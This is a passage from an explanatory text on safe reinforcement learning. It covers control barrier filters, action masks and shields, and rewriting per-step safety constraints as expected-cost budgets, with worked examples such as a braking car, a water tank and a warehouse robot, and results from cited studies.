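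RL-CBF also trains a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and adds its output to the agent's proposal. Suppose the agent proposes braking at 1 and the filter applies 2.5. An ordinary algorithm would look for improvements around 1, an action the car never took. With the learned correction added, the next round of learning starts near 2.5.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. In the initial model, the mass and length were both 40% too high. The pendulum never left the safe region during training, while the same learning algorithms without a filter often did. The filter held the pendulum near the edge of the region under the first policy but no longer had to intervene by the last one.

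In a second test, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 metres from the cars in front and behind. There were no violations with the filter, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, but its filtered version still kept the required distance. This is the filter's main advantage over RCRL and similar methods, which become safe only if training succeeds.

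The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate to within the allowed uncertainty, the actuators are strong enough to satisfy the rule, and h is valid. Cheng and colleagues assumed a valid h.

### When the model is wrong

A filter can allow for model error with a margin ρ. Suppose h is 10, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.3. The filter requires a predicted next value of at least 9.3, so the true value is at least 9 if the prediction is no more than 0.3 too high. Choosing ρ is difficult when the policy is still changing.

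Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied filters that use learned Koopman models. A Koopman model describes the state by a longer list of features chosen to evolve roughly linearly, which keeps the filter's optimization problem a quadratic program. Kushwaha and Biron set the filter's margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on data from an initial policy. On policies from later in training, the margin covered as little as 3% of steps with simulated quadrotors and 0.2% with the running robot HalfCheetah.

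The cause was the training data. The initial policy added little random variation to its actions, so only about 3% of their variance was independent of the state. The model therefore could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that prompted it. Its estimate of the effect even had the wrong direction for one of a quadrotor's four motors. More variation in the data raised the median coverage to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. Recalculating the margin without improving the model made the margin 5 to 13 times larger, which used up much of the force available for corrections.

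On two running tasks where the model stayed inaccurate even with better data, Kushwaha and Biron let the margin grow or shrink during training according to the observed errors. With a fixed margin, the robots broke their speed limit on 32% of steps in one task and 72% in the other. With the adaptive margin, those rates fell to 2.4% and 0.0%.

Another approach is to plan for a set of plausible models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) change the agent's action just enough that a backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards, even under the worst model in the set. Their guarantee holds with high probability, but only for a fixed number of steps, because unbounded noise, like the gusts in the last section, generally rules out an indefinite guarantee.

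A designer can also test the filtered policy directly. Kushwaha and Biron run 300 new episodes, and if at most eight are unsafe, they conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of all episodes would be unsafe. The test requires no assumptions about the model, but it only limits the probability of an unsafe episode, which is a much weaker guarantee than a per-step constraint. Of 120 policies they trained without a filter, 78 passed the test as they were and 114 passed with a filter added. For running robots trained with no safety signal, the filter reduced the average return from 7,267 to 543, largely by slowing them down.

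### When the actuators are too weak

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4, but h is still computed with a = 5. At 45 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 5, and the rule with α = 1 requires braking at 3.75. The brakes can deliver that, so the filter gives no warning. But the car needs 50 metres to stop, so even full braking would end in a collision at about 6 metres per second. The designer can avoid this by using a = 4 in h, but the car will then brake earlier on dry roads.

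Kushwaha and Biron found a similar failure when they made a simulated quadrotor 5% heavier. It fell below its minimum altitude in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks, even after they replaced the filter's learned model with the simulator's model for the normal weight. The thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the available correction. An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier also failed in every episode. Kushwaha and Biron then chose new margins by testing under a mixture of disturbances. These margins were mostly two to eight times the original ones, and they reduced the share of episodes with the extra weight that failed to between 0% and 16%.

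Larger margins do not help if the right response takes several steps. In another task, a robot ran along a corridor and could push only in the direction it faced. To avoid a wall, it had to turn before pushing, but the filter looked only one step ahead. The filtered agent was unsafe in 26% of episodes, compared with 16% for an agent trained on an expected-cost budget. Even a margin eight times larger did not produce a policy that passed the safety test.

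### Finding a valid barrier function

We can derive a valid h for the car with a line of algebra, but no such formula exists for most robots, and calculating the feasible set on a grid is impractical with more than a few state variables.

A backup policy can avoid this problem. The designer first finds a small set of states that a simple controller can certainly keep safe, such as a slow hover. At each step, the computer simulates what would happen if the backup policy took over. The value of h is the lowest safety margin along that path, or the margin by which the path ends inside the small set, whichever is lower. For the car, the backup policy is full braking, and the small set contains the states in which the car has stopped. The shortest distance along the path is then the current distance minus v²/(2a), which is the h used above.

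This h is valid by construction because the backup action always satisfies the rule. However, a poor backup policy makes the permitted region small. For example, if the simulation covers only two seconds, full braking can stop the car only from speeds up to 10 metres per second, so every faster state falls outside the region, no matter how far away the wall is.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup policy with reinforcement learning. They reward the policy for reaching the small set safely, and give a larger reward for reaching it sooner. They don't need to prove anything about the policy, because the simulation checks it at every step. A bad backup policy shrinks the permitted region but doesn't make it unsafe. They then train a second policy for the task itself, with the filter as its last layer.

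They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, under a ceiling at 3 metres. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 metres |
| Filter with a hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 metres |
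| Filter with a hand-designed barrier function | 100% | 3.71 metres |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 metres |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 metres |

All three filters prevented violations, so the quality of h affected only how well the quadrotor did its task. The hand-designed barrier function could correct only the thrust, because the quadrotor's rotation affects its altitude less directly. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. With two walls added, the filter checked 312 inequalities per decision in 0.82 milliseconds, and there were still no violations. These results depend on exact knowledge of the dynamics, which would not be available for a real quadrotor as it is in the simulator.

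### Barriers for some limits, a budget for the rest

A filter protects only the limits for which the designer has written a barrier function. In the three-dimensional quadrotor tracking task of Kushwaha and Biron, only the minimum altitude had one. The filtered agent never broke it, but it broke limits on speed, angle or rotation on 12.6% of steps. They then added a Lagrange multiplier with a budget that allowed violations on 1% of steps. The table shows this task and one in which a cart balances a pole while following a moving target:

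| Method | Cart and pole: return | Cart and pole: episodes breaking a barrier limit | Quadrotor: return | Quadrotor: steps breaking any limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 136 | 0% | 213 | 12.6% |
| Multiplier only | 137 | 9.6% | 204 | 0% |
| Both | 132 | 0% | 204 | 0% |

The multiplier alone met its budget on the cart task, with violations on 0.3% of steps, but almost one episode in ten contained a violation. Combining the multiplier with the filter removed both kinds of failure and reduced the return by about 4% compared with the filter alone.

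### What a filter does to learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a perfect filter doesn't reduce the reward an agent can earn, though many researchers have assumed that any filter must. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest feasible set, so every safe policy, including the best one, passes through unchanged. If the agent proposes unsafe actions, the filtered actions still form a safe policy, which can't earn more than the best safe policy. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has therefore found the best safe policy.

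Barrier filters are usually stricter than this. At 50 metres, the car could keep its speed for another half second and still stop in time, but with α = 1 the filter makes it brake immediately. If braking early reduces reward, the filtered policy is suboptimal, and more training cannot fix that.

Oh and colleagues tested a different type of filter, which hands control to a backup policy when an action looks unsafe. When the filter simulated the backup policy at each step, a simulated car had no violations during training on two tasks. When the filter relied on a learned safety value instead, the car had some violations, but fewer than with CPO or an unfiltered agent. The final rewards matched or exceeded those of CPO and the unfiltered agent.

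An agent that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained quadrotor policy, the share of safe episodes dropped from 100% to 0%. Training without the filter and adding it afterwards kept every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41–45% larger. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the system can then alternate between the policy's action and the filter's correction.

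Filters can also remove the signal that an agent learns from. In the thruster example, proposals of (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1) all become (2, 2), so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. An accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, so it provides no signal for moving the proposal from (−1, −1) towards the safe region, even if the best action lies inside it.

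In one of Kushwaha and Biron's cart-and-pole experiments, the filter completely stalled four of ten training runs. In a stalled run, it mapped 55% of the possible actions to a single action, and the critic's value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range. They then subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction. With this penalty, a proposal of (−1, −1) scores worse than (1, 1), which gives the agent a direction in which to improve, and all four runs recovered. The penalty is also meant to reduce dependence on the filter, but the results were mixed. With the filter switched off, the quadrotor policies were unsafe in at most 2.1% of episodes on average in any task, but the cart-and-pole policies were unsafe in 15% and 30%.

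Markgraf and colleagues compared making the filter part of the environment, so that the agent learns its effects from experience, with making it part of the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how each correction depends on the proposed action. Both arrangements have the same optimal value, but aliasing does more damage in the second because the calculated effect of moving straight towards the safe region is always zero. In the first, an imperfect critic may still give some useful slope. With deterministic policies, several runs of the second arrangement failed to converge. After the researchers added penalties, it did at least as well as the first on all four test tasks, but took three to 12 times as much computing time. However, in a navigation task where the best route passed close to obstacles, a penalty slightly reduced the return of agents with random policies.

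Even a filter that works perfectly can stop a robot from finishing its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, and its policy always steers straight at it. At the edge of the pillar, the permitted velocity closest to the policy's choice is zero, so the robot stands still forever without breaking the constraint. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, list such unwanted resting points among the side effects of filtering, along with endless loops and unbounded paths. For linear systems, they tune the controller and the filter together, and in their obstacle-avoidance simulations this could remove resting points that would otherwise trap the robot.

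## Action masks and shields

A barrier filter corrects a continuous action, such as a braking force. When the agent instead chooses from a list of separate actions, a rule called an action mask can remove the forbidden ones in each state before it chooses. A shield uses a model of the environment and a safety rule to identify unsafe actions, and either removes them in advance or replaces them after the agent has chosen. Masks and shields can both enforce a per-step constraint from the first step of training if the designer knows what each action can lead to.

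### How a mask works

A policy network gives every action on the list a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of an action is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. A mask replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before this step. The forbidden action then has a probability of practically zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion so that they still add up to 1. (Developers can mask a language model's choice of next word in the same way.)

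*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four actions that each have a score of 1 and so a probability of 0.25. If a mask forbids the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third. Suppose the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. A policy gradient algorithm then adjusts the scores to make that action more likely. Without the mask, the adjustments are proportional to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With it, they are proportional to 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The third score stays the same because it has no effect on what the agent does.

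Huang and Ontañón proved that the policy gradient remains valid when a mask is applied between the network's output and the choice of action. In any given state, the mask either leaves an action's score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy is therefore differentiable too, and the usual formula gives its gradient. The algorithm only has to use the masked probabilities both to pick actions and to update the network.

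One study tested masks in a simple strategy game in which the agent selects a unit and sends it to harvest resources. On the largest map, a random selection is valid about once in 300 tries. Agents trained with a mask reached a reward of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that were penalized for invalid selections reached 40 only on the smallest map, with one penalty size, and never averaged more than 1 on the larger maps. However, the masked agents came to depend on the mask, and their reward on the largest map fell from 40 to 17 when it was removed.

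*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) explains one way training without a mask does damage. When the algorithm makes an invalid action less likely in states the agent has visited, the network's shared features also make it less likely in states the agent hasn't reached yet, where the action may be valid and useful.

In these games, the rules determine which actions are invalid. A safety mask has to remove actions that are possible but harmful, and the harm may come much later.

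### A corridor with no way back

Suppose a warehouse robot has no reverse gear and must move at every step. It travels between a loading bay and a junction. At the junction it can also turn into a corridor of three cells, C1, C2 and C3, which ends at a stairwell.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Bay | slow | junction |
| Bay | fast | junction (95%), or a skid into C1 (5%) |
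| Junction | straight on | bay |
| Junction | turn | C1 |
| C1 | ahead | C2 |
| C2 | ahead | C3 |
| C3 | ahead | stairwell |

A mask that looks one step ahead forbids only actions that can lead directly to the stairwell. It therefore allows the turn at the junction, and three steps later the robot is in C3 with no permitted action. The mask would have to look four steps ahead to forbid the turn, or 51 steps ahead if the corridor had 50 cells.

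Backward elimination solves the problem for corridors of any length:

1. Delete every unsafe state.
2. Delete every action that may lead to a deleted state, however unlikely that is.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Here the procedure starts by deleting the stairwell and then works back along the corridor:

| Round | Actions deleted | States deleted |
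|---|---|---|
| 1 | ahead in C3 | C3 |
| 2 | ahead in C2 | C2 |
| 3 | ahead in C1 | C1 |
| 4 | turn at the junction, fast at the bay | none |

The bay and the junction remain, with one action each. In general, every remaining state has at least one remaining action, and these actions lead only to other remaining states, so an agent that starts in one of these states can stay safe forever. From a deleted state, every action has some chance of leading to a state deleted earlier, and this chain of states ends at the harm, so no policy starting there is safe with probability 1. The remaining states are therefore exactly the feasible set, and the remaining actions are the permitted ones.

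The designer needs to know which outcomes are possible, such as a skid, but not how likely they are. If the constraint also limits the cost of each action, step 1 deletes every action with a cost above w. For the delivery robot, the procedure deletes the fallen state and then the short route. The "delivered" state needs a dummy action that leads back to itself, because otherwise step 3 would delete the robot's goal.

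### Rules that involve time

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an agent controls the valve of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The researchers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. With steps of one second, the rule for opening the valve is

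G( (close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open) )

If the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it must stay open for the two steps after that.

A program converts the rules into an automaton, a small machine whose state records the history the rules depend on, such as how long the valve has been open. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment can do. In the tank's abstraction, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 when the valve is open. Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a model with 602 states. The program treats this model as a game in which the environment can produce any outcome the abstraction allows, and uses backward elimination to find the states from which the agent can always obey the rules.

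The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and can add 6 litres, raising the level from 93 to 99. A mask that checked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow two seconds later.

The abstraction leaves out the heater. Its energy use depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, and the agent can learn this by trial and error while the shield keeps the level within limits. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield enforces the rules in every environment that fits the abstraction, which makes the shield a per-step constraint on the combined state. They also proved that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

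### Shields that allow some risk

Ruling out every possible violation can leave an agent with very little freedom. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an agent crossed a slippery grid with a pit. Without a shield, the agent fell in with probability 12.5%. A classical shield, which allows no avoidable risk, prevented every fall but accepted only 2% of the agent's choices.

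Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a looser kind of shield. For each action, a program computes the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent can achieve after taking that action. In the standard version, the shield blocks an action if this risk is more than 1/δ times the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. In tests that included PAC-MAN, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes than unshielded ones.

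If the safest action has no risk, this rule allows no risk. Another version therefore allows a fixed amount of extra risk. But neither version limits the risk of a whole episode. Suppose a robot comes to a bridge 100 times per episode. Each crossing has a 1% chance of a fall, and a detour has none. A shield with an allowance of 1% accepts every crossing, because it judges each one as if the robot will take the detour from then on. A robot that crosses every time falls in about 63% of its episodes.

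Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and accept every policy that meets it, unless the limit is zero. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both exceeds it. If the agent proposes the disastrous action in the left room, the shield cannot determine whether to allow it, because that depends on what the agent would have done in the right room.

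Their own shields guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, but take away some of its freedom. Each starts as a classical shield, then tests choices the agent has proposed, one at a time. It adds a choice if even the worst policy it would then allow stays within the limit. The order matters, because permitting the disastrous action in the left room rules it out in the right one. An "offline" shield uses recorded episodes, while an "online" shield starts with none and updates after each episode. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee, because it could then permit the disastrous action in whichever room the agent entered.

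The next table shows a delivery task with a 20% limit on the probability of a crash. The agent had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed extra risk per action | 24% | 100% |
| Built online | 16% | 54% |
| Built offline | 20% | 66% |

When the agent acted at random in the same task, the online and offline shields were no more permissive than the classical shield. They also require exact transition probabilities, which the classical shield doesn't.

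A limit on crash probability is a kind of expected-cost budget, so these new shields enforce such a budget in every training episode by blocking actions, without a Lagrange multiplier.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to keep an agent's actions safe. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or one chosen by a "failsafe" controller. Projection, which barrier filters use, changes an unsafe action to the closest safe one.

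The two test tasks were balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. The researchers trained five learning algorithms, with ten runs per setting, and added random disturbances of limited size to the quadrotor. All three methods used the same set of safe states, so they differed only in how they corrected actions. None had any violations. The table gives average rewards on the quadrotor task after training for three of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

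| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, list of actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Replacement, failsafe action | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward than projection or masking, averaged over all five algorithms. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites this result in favour of replacement. However, the ranking is not very firm, because a different protected method was best in each column and many of the gaps are no larger than the variation within a method. With PPO and a list of actions, for example, random replacement averaged −0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Both tasks are also small balancing problems.

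In the benchmark, projection changed 52% of the soft actor-critic agent's actions, while random replacement changed 5%. Projection moves an unsafe action only as far as the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that this often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so the agent's next proposal is more likely to be unsafe too.

They also varied what the agent learns from a correction. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward after each correction gave the best average results for both replacement and projection. Training on the replacement action as if the agent had chosen it worked badly with PPO, which assumes its training data come from its own policy. With continuous actions and random replacement, the shield corrected 86% of PPO's actions, compared with 23% when the agent learned from its original proposals. TD3, which can learn from other policies' actions, did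 not have this problem.

### Masks for continuous actions

Continuous actions can't be listed, so a mask can't delete the unsafe ones individually. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of actions to fit inside the safe set. If actions range from −1 to 1 and those from −0.2 to 0.2 are safe, their mask multiplies every proposed action by 0.2. But the rescaled range must have the same centre as the full one. If the safe actions run from −0.2 to 0.9, the mask can still use only −0.2 to 0.2, which excludes almost two thirds of the safe actions. If they run from 0.3 to 1, no suitable range exists. This may help explain why masking worked well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

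A ray mask removes this requirement. It draws a line from a point near the middle of the safe set through the proposed action, then shrinks distances along that line until the whole range of possible proposals fits inside the set. Suppose proposals range from −1 to 1 and safe actions from 0.3 to 1, with the middle at 0.65. The mask scales proposals between −1 and 0.65 evenly into the range from 0.3 to 0.65, and leaves those above 0.65 unchanged. Different proposals therefore lead to different actions, which avoids the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues found with projection.

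The drawback is that the mask also changes proposals that were already safe, such as 0.3, which becomes about 0.58. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared a smooth version of the ray mask, which adjusts all actions, with one that leaves safe actions alone. The smooth version produced better final policies. On an energy-system task, the version that leaves safe actions alone learned faster at first but ended with a worse policy. For learning, making the correction smooth seems to matter more than leaving safe actions unchanged.

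### Errors in the model

All these guarantees hold only if the model is right. If the real inflow to the tank can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues also stops protecting the tank once it detects an outcome that the abstraction ruled out, and allows every action from then on. This happens because the program counts such outcomes as wins for the agent, since the rules have to hold only in environments that fit the abstraction. A designer can add an alarm or a backup controller.

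The model doesn't have to be accurate, though, as long as it includes everything that can happen. If the designer allows for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the limit for opening the valve drops from 93 litres to 90, which reduces the usable capacity. Krasowski and colleagues also describe masks that check each observed transition against several candidate models and stay safe if at least one is correct.

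Another response is to learn the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) estimates the transition probabilities while the agent explores and computes a probabilistic shield from the estimates. The method must then balance exploration with safety while the estimates are still poor. Trial data can't show that an outcome is impossible, so a classical shield needs some knowledge from another source.

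A shield built from data therefore usually has a weaker guarantee. The one in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps the next state inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. Even a small ε can add up to a large risk over a long episode. The shield also needs an initial safe set.

### States with no permitted action

A mask can block every action, as the one-step mask did in C3. After backward elimination, this can't happen to an agent that starts in a remaining state, as long as the model is correct. It can still happen if the agent starts elsewhere or if an unmodelled event moves it out of the remaining states. The software then needs a fallback, such as a failsafe controller or the action with the lowest risk of a violation.

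Sometimes no policy can satisfy the rule, so the procedure deletes every state. If another driver could ram a car at any moment, enforcing a rule against all collisions would delete every state in which the car is on the road. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often weaken the rule to "legal safety", which doesn't count unavoidable collisions that others cause. A designer who knows the probabilities can also accept a small risk and use a probabilistic shield.

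### Abstractions that are too coarse

A simplified model can make safe actions look dangerous. Suppose the tank's abstraction records the level only in bands of 10 litres. A level of 75 litres falls in the 70–80 band. In the abstraction, each second of inflow could raise the level by one band, so three seconds could make the tank overflow. The shield would therefore forbid opening the valve at 70 litres or more, although opening it is safe up to 93 litres. With two bands of 50 litres, the procedure would delete every state.

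*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) tested masks on three planning problems. Masks that encoded human knowledge, such as rules of thumb, improved performance, especially early in training, but overly strict ones kept the agent from learning the best policy.

A finer abstraction fixes this, but its size grows exponentially with the number of variables. It needs only the variables that matter for safety, so the tank's heater could be left out. For continuous systems, a program can also wait until the agent proposes an action and then compute the set of states that action could lead to. Krasowski and colleagues note that for most ways of representing these sets, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables.

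## Rewriting one kind of constraint as the other

According to the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues, the main open-source packages for safe reinforcement learning mostly implement budgets, which limit either the expected total cost or the total cost of every episode. A designer with a per-step constraint can therefore save work by rewriting it as a budget. Rewriting a budget as a per-step constraint is also useful, because an agent can check a condition on one step as it acts, while a total depends on the rest of the episode. Some of these translations permit exactly the same policies as the original constraint, but others are too strict or too loose, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

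### A budget of zero

Suppose no step may have any cost, so w = 0. An expected-cost budget of d = 0 permits exactly the same policies.

To see why, let C be the discounted total cost of an episode, the sum of the terms γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ). Costs are never negative, so C isn't either. If C were at least x > 0 with probability q, its expected value would be at least qx. So if the expected value is 0, C has probability 0 of being at least 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and is therefore 0 almost surely. Since no term is negative and γᵗ is positive, every cost is then 0 almost surely too. Conversely, if the cost of every step is almost surely 0, the expected total is 0.

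For a limit w above 0, the designer replaces the cost c with the excess, max(c − w, 0), and sets the budget for that excess to zero. If a motor's maximum torque is 50, a torque of 60 has a cost of 10 and a torque of 45 has a cost of 0.

The proof fails if costs can be negative. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested a cost equal to the distance a robot moved towards the nearest hazard at each step, which is negative when the robot moves away. Without discounting, these costs add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot can drive through a hazard and cancel the cost of approaching it by moving away. Robots trained on this cost with either of two algorithms kept entering hazards.

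The equivalence also fails for any discounted budget above zero, however small, because a violation that comes late enough still fits within it.

### Why learning algorithms miss a target of zero

No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so a zero budget never meets the Slater condition, and a finite Lagrange multiplier λ may not be enough to enforce it. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns a reward of x and crashes with probability x². With a penalty of λ per crash, its best speed is 1/(2λ). The crash probability is then 1% at λ = 5 and 0.01% at λ = 50, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

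The delivery robot has only two routes, so a finite λ works, but the required λ grows as the danger gets rarer. The short route earns 4 more than the long one. If the short route leads to a fall with probability q, the robot avoids it only when λ exceeds 4/q, which is 200 for q = 2% and 4 million for q = one in a million. The usual update also raises λ more slowly when falls are rare, because it adds K times the measured cost in each round. With K = 1,000 and exact measurements, λ reaches 200 after ten rounds for q = 2%. For q = 0.1%, λ must reach 4,000 and rises by only 1 per round, so a danger 20 times rarer takes 400 times as many rounds.

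Discounting doesn't affect the proof, since any positive weight is enough, but it weakens the learning signal. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066. If the agent gets its reward immediately and causes harm 500 steps later, the penalty has to be about 150 times larger than for immediate harm.

With a budget of zero, the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, so if it overshoots, the penalty can outweigh the reward. This may explain why Ganai and colleagues got low reward from PPO-Lagrangian with a zero budget.

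### AutoCost

He et al. studied this failure in Safety Gym, using CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. With a cost limit of 0.5, both algorithms brought the average cost per episode down to about 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither reached zero violations, even after training converged. The cost tended to oscillate around its limit, and since it cannot be negative, any oscillation around a limit of 0 takes it above the limit.

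The first approach was to set limits below zero, which no policy can meet. CPO then had almost no violations at a limit of −0.1 and none at −1, but its reward dropped sharply because every update went into reducing cost. Negative limits made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. The second approach was to add a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard, without subtracting any for moving away. PPO-Lagrangian ended with almost no violations and a good reward, while CPO quickly reached zero violations but got much less reward.

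AutoCost searches for a suitable cost automatically. It adds an extra cost to the original one, using a small neural network with 41 parameters that takes the robot's distance sensor readings as input. The search starts with 50 random versions of this network. It trains a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent with each version, keeps the 10% of versions with the fewest real violations, and changes them randomly to produce the next 50. Once more than 10% of the versions lead to zero violations, it keeps those with the highest reward. No version in the first generation led to zero violations, but the number that did grew over later generations.

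The best extra cost penalized the robot for being next to a hazard, so it acted as a safety margin. With this cost, both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached zero measured violations on the original task, on tasks with other goals and obstacles, and with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian did, because CPO never learned to move usefully. The extra cost lowered rewards. A margin that the researchers tuned by hand also led to zero violations, but it lowered rewards much more.

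During training, the sum of the original and extra costs never fell to its limit of zero. The algorithms exceeded their limit as before, but the new limit was strict enough that they still met the original one. The method therefore compensates for the algorithms' failure to meet their limits but doesn't fix it. It gives no guarantee, because an agent with a small probability of a violation could still have none in the test episodes. The search is also poorly suited to real-world learning, since each generation trains 100 agents, many of which run into hazards.

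### Counting violations

Sometimes the designer can accept a small probability δ that an episode contains a violation. The usual way to write this as an expected-cost constraint is to assign a cost of 1 to unsafe states and 0 to all others, then set a budget of δ on the expected undiscounted total.

This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). Let the events be "unsafe at step 0", "unsafe at step 1" and so on. The sum of their probabilities is the expected number of unsafe steps, so if that number is at most δ, the probability of any violation is too. The expected number equals the probability if an episode can contain at most one unsafe step, for example because a violation ends it. The delivery robot's budget of 0.01 is therefore exactly a 1% limit on the probability of a fall. If violations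 can last for many steps, the budget is stricter than it needs to be.

Discounting breaks the translation in the opposite direction. Mestres and colleagues work out by how much for a scheme that gives each of an episode's N steps an equal share of the allowed probability, δ/N. Each share has the same discount as the violations of that step, so the budget is (δ/N)(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹). The probability of a violation is then at most δκ, where

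κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾)/N

For episodes of 1,000 steps and a target of δ = 1%, the guarantee depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Guaranteed limit on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 1.05% |
| 0.999 | 1.7% |
| 0.995 | 30% |
| 0.99 | none |

In the last row κ is about 2,293, so the formula gives an upper limit of 2,293% on the probability, which rules nothing out. A tighter proof would not help, because a policy that breaks the rule at step 700 of every episode has an expected discounted cost of 0.0009, which is within that row's budget of about 0.001.

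Dividing each step's share by κ fixes this. The budget becomes δγᴺ⁻¹, and since every violation has a weight of at least γᴺ⁻¹, the probability of a violation is again at most δ. For γ = 0.99, this budget is about 0.0000004. It allows a 1% probability of a violation at the last step but only about one in 2.3 million at the first, so it is far too strict about early harm.

Leaving costs undiscounted would avoid the problem. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless found that a discount below 1 and a smoother cost worked better in practice. When they constrained the probability of a violation directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse. With the smoother cost, an unsafe state still costs almost 1, but the cost of a safe state falls slightly as the robot gets further from the boundary, which gives the algorithm a direction to improve in. They used this method to train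 a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. On the squatting task, their policy was safer than those trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO's and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian's. The measured safety was much higher than the formally guaranteed level, and the experiments did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

### Charging only for a new maximum

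An indicator cost ignores how severe each violation is. To limit the severity of the worst step, a designer can use a sum that equals the maximum. Let Mₜ be the highest cost before step t, starting at 0. The agent pays only when it exceeds this record:

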